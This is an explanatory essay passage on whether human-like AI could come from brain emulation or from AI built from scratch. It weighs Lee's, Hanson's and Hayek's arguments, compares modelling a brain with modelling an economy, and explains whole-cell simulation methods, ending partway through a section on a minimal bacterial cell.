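# Whole-cell simulation, brain emulation and AI built from scratch: can human-like intelligence be reached by copying biology?

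## What are the two routes to human-like AI, copying the brain and building from scratch?

Human-like AI is software that could do the range of intellectual work a person can do. People have proposed two main ways to create it. The first is to copy a human brain by scanning it in fine detail, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model. This is usually called whole brain emulation, or "uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson calls the resulting copy an "em". The second is to build AI from scratch by writing or training a program that behaves intelligently, using whatever internal methods work, as engineers have done with today's chatbots.

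Copying the human brain is attractive because the brain already works, so a good enough copy should work too, even if nobody understands why. Critics doubt that biology can be copied well enough. A single living cell runs on a vast number of interlocking chemical reactions, and some sceptics argue that modelling even one cell, let alone a whole brain, is as hard as modelling an economy. People in this dispute have also used the words "simulate" and "emulate" in different ways.

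### Cells, neurons, synapses and spikes

A cell is the smallest unit of life. It is a droplet of watery fluid inside a fatty membrane, and it contains many kinds of protein and, in nearly all cases, the DNA that holds the instructions for building them. Proteins carry out most of the cell's functions. Some speed up chemical reactions, and others form channels in the membrane that let ions (electrically charged atoms) pass in and out.

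Neurons are cells specialised for signalling. A typical neuron collects inputs on branches called dendrites and sends its output along one long fibre, the axon. The inputs raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage near the start of the axon rises past a threshold, ion channels open one after another and an electrical pulse called a spike, lasting about a thousandth of a second, runs down the fibre.

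There is usually a synapse, or contact site, where an axon meets another neuron. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes synapses as combining the transmission of signals with their storage. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which slightly changes the next neuron's voltage. Signals are stored in the strength of the synapse, which is how much it changes that voltage. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists think much of memory consists of these changes in strength. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators (such as dopamine), spread more widely and alter how whole populations of neurons respond.

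The standard count for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. The brain also has about 84 billion other cells, most of them supporting cells called glia, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The figure of 86 billion is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. These differences do not affect the argument about emulation.

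Synapses are far more numerous. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that the human cortex has about 100 trillion dendritic spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, and that a single large cortical neuron can form about 30,000 synapses. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts 302 neurons in total in the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 70 million in a mouse.

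### What counts as an emulation

After hearing Hanson describe brain emulation on a podcast, the writer Timothy B. Lee objected to the word "emulation". In computing, an emulator lets a new machine run games written for an old console. Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) that emulators work because the console's designers followed a specification, which fixes the aspects of the machine that matter. A programmer can re-implement those aspects exactly and ignore the rest. A brain has no designer and therefore no specification, so anyone modelling it has to guess which details matter. Lee calls a model built on such guesses a simulation, which he says is "never more than approximately right". By his definition, nobody can emulate a brain or any other natural system.

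Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had drawn the line elsewhere. For them a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces the results, at some chosen level of description. They give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and let a rule g turn the state into outputs O:

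x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states have been relabelled one for one, so that it produces those outputs by going through the same steps.

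Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow so large that no copy could match its original for long. They suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the random noise already present in the brain. Such a copy would soon diverge from the original, but only by doing things the original might have done.

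*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and illustrates it with a diary. Suppose someone trains a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. Schons even calls language models successful brain *simulations*, since they match some human behaviour by means that have little to do with brain tissue.

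From here on, "emulation" is used as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, to mean a model that recreates a system's internal architecture closely enough to behave as the system does, for the same reasons. "Simulation" is looser and covers any computer model that imitates a system approximately and leaves out details the modeller judges unimportant. These definitions don't show that Lee is wrong. Researchers still have to find out which details of a brain matter, without a specification to consult, and a full brain emulation remains a goal. Schons, who led the 2025 survey and is hopeful about the field, says that no existing brain model is fully biologically accurate.

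### What a brain emulation would need

Hanson explains his idea by analogy with old software. If a program runs only on an obsolete computer, one can watch what it does and write a new program that does something similar, or write an emulator that makes a new computer look like the old one and run the original program unchanged, without knowing how it works. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulating a brain would take brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. He said none of these technologies is good enough yet.

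The scan supplies the brain's structure. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe current practice, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Electron microscopy reveals little about molecules, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which ion channels a membrane contains, so Hanson asks for chemical resolution as well.

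A connectome does not show what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Hanson's second ingredient is a rule for each cell type that describes how the cell's output depends on its input and how that response changes with experience. Finding such rules is sometimes called functionalization. The rules contain parameters, which are numbers the model needs but cannot derive, such as the strength of a given synapse. A computer uses the structure, rules and parameters to update the whole system from moment to moment.

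How much understanding does this presuppose? Very little, if Hanson is right. In Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*|

In his reply to Lee, he argues that the only requirement is a decent model of each cell type as a signal processor. He bases this on a property he calls decoupling: the output of a signal-processing system depends on few of its physical details, because the system would work badly if all the others interfered. Sandberg and Bostrom also think an emulator could do without a theory of how the whole brain produces thought, but they add that modellers would still need some grasp of function, if only to know which data to collect.

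Zanichelli and colleagues also list three capabilities: mapping the brain's structure, running the model and, unlike Hanson, recording living brains at work. Wiring alone leaves many of the model's parameters undetermined, and recordings help to set them and later to test the result. In effect, the recordings are part of what is needed to build Hanson's cell models.

### The ladder of levels

The level of detail, meaning the smallest thing a model represents separately, determines how good the scan, the cell models and the computers must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

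| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain regions as working units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
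| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger assemblies |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
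| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the level above and adds to it. A model at level 1 or 2 needs little computing power, but its maker must already understand what the brain's regions compute, which nobody fully does. Models near the bottom rely on physics that is better understood, but they need much more measurement and computing power, so much that level 11 may be impossible in principle.

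Emulating the brain at an intermediate level of detail can suffice only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events on the larger scale do not depend on the exact details of the smaller one. Computers have scale separation because a program runs the same whatever the exact currents in the chip, as long as each still registers as a one or a zero. Turbulent fluids lack it. Whether brains have it, and at which level, is an empirical question, though most participants at the 2007 workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough.

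### Three routes rather than two

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) divides the field into brain emulation, de novo AI, and a middle course called neuromorphic AI. In brain emulation, engineers scan a particular person's brain, translate the scan into a model and run it, and the resulting intelligence resembles that person's. De novo AI uses algorithms that people devise from scratch. Neuromorphic AI borrows key features of the brain's architecture without copying any individual's brain. A model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between emulation and neuromorphic AI.

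The routes require different knowledge. In Eth's analysis, AI built from scratch needs computing hardware and AI research, and neuroscience is optional. Neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of how the brain achieves what it does. Emulation can work with less of this understanding but needs much more detailed knowledge of the brain, and probably more computing power, because it must reproduce many features that an engineer would have left out.

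Today's large neural networks belong with de novo AI, on the understanding that "devise" includes "train". The label is not perfectly clean. Their units are a distant simplification of neurons, and a strict reader might see a trace of the neuromorphic in that. But nobody derives their connections from a brain: training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions improve. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" for brain-inspired computer chips, which is closer to the word's original sense and a separate matter from Eth's.)

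Lee rejected copying the brain, but he still expected AI research to draw on it. In the comments under his second post, *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, he guessed that strong AI, if it ever came, would come from understanding the brain at a high level and then rebuilding its functions with conventional software. In Eth's terms, this is close to the neuromorphic route.

### Where the simulation of cells comes in

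Biologists simulate cells for reasons other than building AI, such as medicine. Their most ambitious product is the whole-cell model, a mechanistic simulation meant to cover every known gene and process of one cell over its life cycle. A learned cell model is instead a neural network that uses past measurements to predict, for example, how cells will respond to a drug, without simulating their chemistry. Companies often market this kind of model, too, as a "virtual cell".

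Neither kind of model is in itself a step towards AI. Whole-cell simulation matters for brain emulation only if the emulation must include the chemistry of the brain's cells, roughly level 6 or deeper. If level 4 or 5 is enough, an emulation has to reproduce how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, but it can leave out most of what keeps the neuron alive, including repair, the breakdown of sugar and most gene regulation. Cell simulations might still help to establish which of those processes are safe to omit. If level 7 or deeper is needed, the emulation would require something like a whole-cell model for each of the brain's tens of billions of neurons, and possibly for the glia as well. Building AI from scratch does not require modelling cells.

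## Is a cell or a brain as hard to model as an economy?

Lee began with his complaint about the word "emulation" and went on to argue, in two blog posts in January 2011, that a modeller's guesses about which details of a brain to leave out would always spoil the copy. He compared the brain with the weather and with proteins. The comparison with an economy comes instead from older work by the economist Friedrich Hayek.

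### Lee's argument against copying natural systems

Lee grants that biologists have fairly good models of nerves. But the models are simplifications, so each simulated neuron will behave slightly differently from the real one, and Lee expects these differences to compound when 100 billion neurons (his round figure) interact. He compares this to weather forecasting, where forecasters leave out details that affect the result and the errors grow until the forecast is useless. He adds that decades of faster computers have improved forecasts only modestly. That is a little harsh, since meteorologists have gained roughly a day of useful forecast per decade, but the gain is small compared with the growth in computing power.

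A modeller can treat a transistor as a simple switch, but a neuron is a complicated living system. Lee saw no reason to think anyone would ever reduce a neuron to manageable mathematics.

Many readers disliked Lee's weather example, and he conceded that their reasons were mostly good. In his second post he turned to proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA and understand the chemistry well, but in 2011 they still could not, in general, compute the shape from the sequence. Lee concluded that someone may know all of a system's parts and the rules by which they interact and still have no practical way to calculate what the system will do. A perfect brain scan combined with perfect neuron models might therefore require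 more computation than any computer could ever perform.

Lee argued that the brain is one of many natural systems that computers simulate badly, though some of his critics thought he was treating it as almost supernatural. In his view, computers are the unusual case because engineers want systems that are easy to reason about, while natural selection doesn't favor that quality. Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains process signals, unlike weather and proteins. That claim about neurons needs its own evidence.

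### Hayek and the comparison with an economy

The economist Friedrich Hayek also wrote a book about the mind, *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought that a nervous system and a market were the same sort of thing, because each has many parts that respond to one another and produce an order that nobody directs. In his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", he argued that the science of such systems can usually offer only "pattern prediction". Scientists can say what kind of order will arise, but not which particular events will make it up. For instance, an economist may know that a cap on rents will cause a housing shortage without knowing which tenant will fail to find a flat.

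For Hayek, the limits on prediction came from what observers can know. *Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) shows that he treated the nervous system as a deterministic machine, though one that keeps adapting. Observers can't predict exactly what it will do because they lack the right data, model and parameters. As they specify the model more fully, the range of outcomes it allows narrows, until in the ideal case only one remains. So on Hayek's account, predicting a pattern and predicting an event differ only in degree.

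He did think there was one firm limit on a system's knowledge of itself. *The Sensory Order* claims that any structure guided by an internal model must be more complex than that model, so a brain could never contain a full model of a brain. The blog post *Can We Ever Model an Economy?* (2010) starts from this passage and compares the mind with an economy. It argues that people can comprehend an economy completely if it is less complex than the mind, but otherwise will only ever comprehend pieces of it. The post leaves open which is more complex, because different theories of complexity seem to give opposite answers.

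Even if Hayek was right that a mind cannot hold a complete model of itself, that limit hardly affects brain emulation. An emulation would run on a computer outside the brain, and that computer can be as large as its builders can afford. No single person would have to hold the whole model in mind, just as no single engineer keeps track of every transistor in a chip.

Caton also reports that the logician Kurt Gödel connected this kind of complexity with Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. In some cases one can only run the program and wait. This is a problem for forecasters, who want the answer early, but not for someone building a copy, who intends to run it anyway. Hanson, in *Roberts On Robots*, concedes that we usually cannot calculate what the brain's parts imply on a large scale. He still holds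 that a good enough model of the parts and their connections must reproduce the brain's overall behaviour. The two statements are compatible, although Lee could fairly answer that "good enough" is the point in dispute, and that someone would have to pay for the computer to run the model.

In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan described what he called the Metaphorical Fallacy, as in the argument that cars are mechanical horses and horses eat oats, so cars eat oats. He accused Hanson of committing it by calling the mind a computer and then concluding that people could upload it like a computer's data. Several commenters protested that Hanson had never argued this way. One of them, Paul Crowley, gave the example of a friend who scans the cavern around an oil drill, rebuilds it in software and simulates its acoustics, none of which requires believing that the cavern is a computer.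 Whether or not Caplan was fair to Hanson, his warning applies equally to anyone who says that the brain is like an economy. Economies are hard to model for particular reasons, and each has to hold for the brain as well before the difficulty carries over.

### Five ways of being hard to model

At least five separate difficulties can make a system hard to model. The system may have too many parts. The model may need parameters that nobody has measured. Small errors may grow into large ones. The parts may adapt, so that a rule that held last year fails today. They may also react to the forecast itself. The scores below are rough judgements.

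| Difficulty | Weather | An economy | A cell | A brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Moderate: countless molecules, but averages over large boxes of air work | Moderate: up to billions of people and firms | High: trillions of atoms, thousands of kinds of molecule | Very high: about 86 billion neurons, on the order of 100 trillion synapses |
| Unmeasured parameters | Low: well-known physics, constant observation | High: tastes, plans and local knowledge | High: many reaction rates unknown in living cells | Very high: values differ from synapse to synapse |
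| Sensitivity to small errors | High | Uncertain, probably high near a crisis | Low to moderate: cells correct many disturbances | High for the exact timing of spikes, probably lower for general behaviour |
| Parts that adapt | None | High | High: cells switch genes on and off | High: synapses change with use |
| Reaction to the forecast | None | High | None | None, unless the person hears the forecast |

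The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to model until the modeller has chosen a level of detail. In *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell*, rbharath estimates that scientists can now simulate molecular systems tens of thousands of times larger than they could fifty years ago, and for billions of times longer. The essay puts the volume of a human sperm cell, a small cell, at 30 cubic micrometres, which is about three trillion atoms at the density of water. The atmosphere has far more atoms, but meteorologists can forecast it because they can average over boxes of air many kilometres wide and lose only part of what matters. A cell is hard to model atom by atom, but whether it is hard to model at a coarser level depends on whether similar averages exist for it.

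Counts can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate that working through the interactions among 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take around 10 million years, even with steadily improving technology. Koch thought the task could be manageable if the brain, like an electronic circuit, is divided into modules that people can study separately. But his estimate is for understanding the tissue. Simulating it is easier, because a simulation needs only the connections that physically exist. Even if each neuron had 30,000 synapses, as a large human cortical neuron can, there would be 60 billion connections, which would take far less than 10 million years to represent.

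Unmeasured parameters are a more serious problem, and one that models of cells, brains and economies share. *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a sceptical essay, points out that models built from neurons and synapses rely on equations fitted to observation, whose parameters differ across the brain and change over time. A Harvard Medical School lecture slide on modelling a whole cell lists the number of parameters, the problem of measuring them, and the question of whether values measured in a test tube still hold inside a living cell. Dementia Researcher's *virtual cells aim to turn raw data into predictive models of biology* notes that mechanistic cell models can also contain only the mechanisms that biologists have discovered.

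Our knowledge of an economy has gaps of a different kind. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recalls Hayek's distinction between scientific knowledge, which people can state in general rules, and knowledge of particular circumstances. One of Hayek's examples of the latter was a shipper who makes a living from the unused space on half-empty steamers. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and some may exist only once there is an occasion to use it. The strength of a synapse, by contrast, is a physical property of tissue. Measuring 100 trillion synapses may be very hard, but better instruments would help.

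The parts of an economy, a cell and a brain all adapt, so a model has to include rules for how they change as well as how they act. Air doesn't adapt, which is one reason Lee's comparison with the weather makes the brain seem easier to model than it is.

Economies differ from cells and brains in how they react to forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that the regularities in past economic data depend on what people expected at the time. If a government bases a new policy on such a regularity, people notice the policy and change their behaviour, and the regularity may disappear. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose that in past data higher inflation went with lower unemployment because employers and workers had not expected the inflation. If a central bank then deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, people may expect it this time, and no jobs will appear.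 Cells have no such expectations. A person can hear a prediction about what she will do and then do the opposite, but emulating her brain does not involve telling her what the emulation will do.

Biologists can also repeat their experiments. They can grow thousands of nearly identical cells, block one protein in half of them and compare the two groups. They can send the same current into the same neuron a hundred times and record each response. Nobody can rerun the British economy of 2008 with a different interest rate. It should therefore be easier to detect that a cell model has left out something important than that an economic model has, if someone runs the right experiment.

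### How well detailed economic models perform

People sometimes make this comparison because economists have tried hard to model economies and have done badly. For example, the United States Federal Reserve uses a large econometric model (a set of equations fitted to past data) called FRB/US. According to Edge's *Collective Awareness*, someone used it in 2006 to estimate the effect of a 20 per cent fall in house prices, and it predicted only a little discomfort. That answer was wrong by a factor of twenty, as house prices fell by almost 30 per cent over the next two years and a financial crisis followed.

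The error arose because FRB/US did not represent the banking system and so could not show banks defaulting, not because of chaos or the number of people in America. Its builders had guessed which parts of the economy they could safely ignore, and one guess was wrong. This is a clear example of Lee's objection about missing specifications, which applies to the brain too. A brain model that leaves out glia, or the slow effects of neuromodulators, might work well in every ordinary test and fail badly in the conditions where they matter. But such a model could be corrected, as the economic models were. Edge also reports that economists added the missing mechanisms after the crisis, and that their models improved.

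Another approach is to include far more detail from the start, as in an agent-based model, a program that represents individuals separately and lets them interact. According to World Finance, biologists and economists both use this technique, biologists with proteins or cells as the agents and economists with people or firms. Economists have been slower to adopt it. *Simulating understanding* contrasts the many simulations in biology with the few in economics.

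*Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of a detailed agent-based model against standard methods. Poledna and colleagues built a model of Austria with millions of separate agents, covering every sector in the national accounts, and used it to forecast figures such as economic growth. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard models: a vector autoregression, which extrapolates a few economic series statistically from their recent past, and a DSGE model, which represents households and firms by a small number of idealised decision-makers. The agent-based model could compete with both on data not used to fit it, and Poledna and colleagues believed it was the first agent-based model to do so.

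Matching a short list of equations is a real achievement, but a modest one for a model with millions of agents. The detail is more useful for studying how a policy affects different parts of the economy. A statistical model that includes only Austria's total output cannot show what happens if the government closes restaurants and leaves factories open. Poledna and colleagues used their model to study the effects of the country's Covid lockdowns sector by sector.

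The physicist-turned-economist Doyne Farmer has pushed this approach furthest. In the first months of the pandemic, his group used a model of which industries supply which others to forecast how far the British economy would shrink in the second quarter of 2020. They predicted a fall of more than a fifth, and the official estimates came within about a percentage point of that. The model treated each industry as a unit and did not simulate individual firms. Farmer now plans to build what his institute, INET Oxford, calls a super simulator, a model of the world economy that represents every company separately and in which companies change their decisions as conditions change.

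So calling a problem "as hard as modelling an economy" is less discouraging than it sounds. Economic models are poor at predicting when a crisis will happen, but they can predict the effects of a known shock quite well if they include the mechanism that transmits it.

### One exact future, or the same kind of behaviour

Lee's weather argument assumes that a copy fails once its errors have snowballed. A small piece of arithmetic shows what is right about this and what is wrong. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it with 4x(1−x), then do the same to the result, and so on:

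x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

One sequence starts at 0.400000 and another at 0.400001. After 10 steps they are at 0.298 and 0.299, and after 15 they are at 0.135 and 0.113. After 20 steps they are at 0.263 and 0.999, and from then on neither helps predict the other. The gap roughly doubles at each step, on average, so twenty steps multiply it by about a million. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately therefore extends the prediction by only about ten steps. This is why even a huge increase in computing power adds days to a weather forecast rather than years.

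In the long run, the two sequences have the same distribution of values, even though the values come in a different order. Both average 0.5, and both spend about a fifth of their time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. The same holds for almost any starting point, although there are exceptions (a sequence that begins at exactly 0.75 stays there forever). Either sequence therefore shows how the other typically behaves, but can't be used to predict its values after step 20. Climate scientists depend on a similar distinction when they estimate how many hot days a region will have in the 2050s without trying to say which days.

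Two of Lee's readers raised this point. Vilhelm S agreed under the first post that a simulated brain would drift away from its original, but he didn't much care whether his copy chose cornflakes or porridge three months later. Under the second post, Joshua Grass proposed keeping a brain alive in a jar, running its scanned copy on a computer, and giving both the same inputs for a year. He would say the copy had predicted the brain if both ended in the same state, and had simulated it if they ended in different states but both still functioned well. Grass thought simulation was possible but prediction was not. Lee told another commenter that he had focused on prediction because Hanson had done so in the interview.

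The readers were right, I think most people would agree, about what a copy is for.

A brain copy needs to match a kind of behaviour, but it doesn't have to match one exact future. If a person's alarm clock failed one morning, their year would soon go slightly differently, but they would still be the same person. Matching a kind of behaviour is close to Hayek's pattern prediction, so someone could accept everything Hayek said about complex phenomena and still expect brain emulation to work.

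Both sequences followed the same rule and differed only in where they started. If the modeller instead gets the rule slightly wrong, using 3.83 in place of 4, an error of about 4 per cent, the sequence soon settles into an endless cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. This is a different kind of behaviour, and the long-run statistics no longer match. Lee was mainly worried about errors of this sort, since he said that models of neurons are simplifications. A copy that diverges from the original has not necessarily failed, but we can't conclude that small errors in modelling neurons are harmless just because small errors in the starting point are.

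Unlike the sequence, a brain also keeps lasting traces of its particular history, in the form of memories. A copy with the right average firing rates but none of a person's memories would not be a copy of that person. Its synapse strengths must match that person's, because they hold much of what the person has learned, but the timing of individual spikes can vary. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise, allows for this. Experiments will have to test whether real neuron models can meet it.

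### Protein folding after AlphaFold

Lee's second example, protein folding, has had a clearer test. In 2011 he wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely, within our lifetimes, to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary sequence of amino acids. His reason was that computer scientists believe the general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

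Two commenters pointed out a weakness in Lee's argument from NP-hardness. One, signing as Peter, noted that NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and that programs often solve typical cases quickly. Lee accepted this but thought his example still held, because even a protein of a few hundred amino acids took an enormous amount of computing. The other, signing as aram, observed that nature doesn't solve the worst cases either. A real protein follows physical forces until it reaches a stable shape, which need not be the best possible one. The work of simulating this grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, not exponentially as NP-hardness suggests, though the computation needed per atom may still be far too great.

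In 2020, less than ten years after Lee's post, the company DeepMind entered its neural network AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, though with varying confidence.

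AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure using patterns learned from data rather than by simulating folding. It was trained on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades. It also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network learned to use clues like this.

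Lee's forecast was therefore wrong for most of the proteins that biologists care about. He was also wrong to infer that everyday cases were hopeless because the general problem was hard. His forecast might still hold if "arbitrary sequence" is read literally, since AlphaFold does less well on proteins with few known relatives and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict, but that would be a weak defence.

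Lee's more general claim has held up better. He said that knowing the parts and the rules does not by itself give an efficient way to calculate the behaviour of the whole. Researchers solved protein folding by using a great many measured examples, not by calculating upwards from the chemistry. Lee had described biologists doing something similar when they gave up on simulating how proteins interact in a cell and instead observed real cells and applied statistics. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with other molecules, so part of the problem he considered harder has also become tractable. But it predicts only structures, from which biologists cannot tell how fast a reaction runs in a living cell or what the cell will do next.

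For brain emulation, the lesson depends on whether there are enough examples to learn from. There is no collection of 100,000 full human brain scans, each paired with a record of the person's behaviour, and nobody expects one. But experimenters can stimulate a single neuron and record its output repeatedly, and a network trained on such recordings might learn how that type of neuron responds without simulating its chemistry. Lee's argument gives no reason to think this impossible.

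## What can simulations of a whole cell do today?

Lee wrote in 2011 that biologists had turned to statistics because they could not calculate how a cell's proteins interact. At that time, nobody had simulated a complete cell. In 2012 a group at Stanford University simulated a whole bacterium, and in 2026 a group at the University of Illinois produced a three-dimensional simulation of a simpler one growing, copying its DNA and dividing. Whole-cell models like these can be used to test Lee's argument directly, because a cell, like a brain, has no specification.

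### How biologists build a whole-cell model

Modellers start by listing every gene in the cell, the protein it encodes, and the reactions that protein takes part in. To make a protein, the cell first copies its gene into a short-lived molecule called messenger RNA (transcription). Large molecular machines called ribosomes then use the messenger RNA as a template to assemble the protein (translation).

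*Emerging whole-cell modeling principles and methods* (2017) proposes that a model should ideally also include the sequence and structure of every large molecule, its place in the cell, the speed of every reaction, and the concentration of every substance inside and outside the cell. To keep the task manageable, the paper recommends modeling small, fast-growing cells in a fluid of known composition.

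A whole-cell model needs a rate for each reaction. Nobody has measured all the rates for any one bacterium, so modellers use many rates from other species. They also have to choose a mathematical method for each process, based largely on how many molecules are involved.

A protein complex called SMC, which clamps onto a bacterium's chromosome and pulls the DNA into loops, makes a simple example. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, simulated up to 50 of these complexes on a chromosome, with average stays of up to 100 seconds. Suppose that 50 are on the DNA, that each stays 100 seconds on average, and that none comes back after falling off. The rate k is then 0.01 per second. Written as a rate equation, the number still on the DNA, B, follows

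dB/dt = −kB,  so B(t) = 50 × e^(−0.01t)

After 100 seconds, 18.4 complexes remain. No real cell contains four tenths of a complex, so this figure is an average over many cells.

Written as random events, the same reaction always involves whole numbers. The computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and uses it to work out how long to wait until the next complex falls off:

waiting time = −ln(u) / (kB)

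With 50 complexes on the DNA, kB is 0.5 per second and the average wait is 2 seconds. If u is 0.3, the wait is 2.4 seconds. The count then drops to 49 and the computer draws a new u. When only one complex is left, the average wait is 100 seconds. This procedure is called the Gillespie algorithm, and each run gives a different result. After 100 seconds, most runs have between 15 and 22 complexes left.

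If there were 50,000 molecules instead of 50, runs would typically differ from the average by only about half a per cent, and the rate equation would give nearly the same answer with much less computing. Modellers therefore tend to use rate equations for plentiful small molecules such as sugars, and to simulate random events for genes, which a bacterium may have in only one or two copies.

A third method, flux balance analysis, doesn't need most of the rates. It assumes that the cell makes each intermediate substance exactly as fast as it uses it, and then finds the combination of reaction speeds that gives the fastest growth. For example, suppose a cell can import 10 sugar molecules a second. Burning one yields 2 units of energy, and using one as building material takes 4. The cell must burn two sugars for every one it builds with, so it can build with at most 3.3 a second. This calculation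 requires no information about the cell's enzymes, but the answer is right only if the cell grows as fast as it can.

The separate calculations also have to exchange results. The Stanford model has 28 submodels, one for each cellular process. According to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, they are linked through 16 shared variables, which include the numbers of each small molecule, RNA and protein. Each submodel calculates what its process does during one second, as if the other processes were paused. The program then updates the shared variables, and every submodel uses the new values for the next second. For instance, if DNA copying has used up most of its building blocks, it has to slow down until metabolism has made more.

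### From the first model to the minimal cell

Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the Stanford model in 2012. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human genital tract with only 525 genes, relatively few of which are poorly understood. Even so, the model required 1,900 parameters taken from more than 900 publications, and nearly 3,000 pages of code, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*.

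Karr's group simulated 128 normal cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that they agreed with experiments on doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity. Users can also delete genes from the model, as *Genome-driven cell engineering review* describes. When Karr's group deleted each gene in turn, the model correctly predicted whether the cell could live without it about 79 per cent of the time. This is a harder test than matching normal growth, because the deletions produce cells unlike those the modellers used to set the parameters.

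The model was also fairly quick. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that simulating one division took ten hours, about as long as the real cell takes to divide. The simulation was this fast partly because it treated the inside of the cell as well mixed, apart from tracking where proteins sat along the chromosome.

Covert's group then modelled *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium with more than 4,000 genes. Their 2020 model covered 1,214 of them, fewer than half of those whose function biologists understood well. It was most useful for checking measurements from different laboratories against one another. When the group used the published figures for ribosomes and RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies genes into RNA), the simulated cell could not grow as fast as real *E. coli*. Some of the figures must therefore have been wrong or incomplete, which nobody could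 have seen by looking at each one alone.

The Illinois group, led by the chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten, instead chose a cell that other scientists had deliberately simplified. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes how researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, transplanted it into a living mycoplasma cell, and then removed genes until little remained beyond what the cell needed to live and divide. The version the group uses, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes, 452 of which encode proteins, on a single ring of DNA about 543,000 base pairs (genetic "letters") long.

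Biologists did not fully understand even this cell. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of the cell's 452 proteins as having unclear functions.

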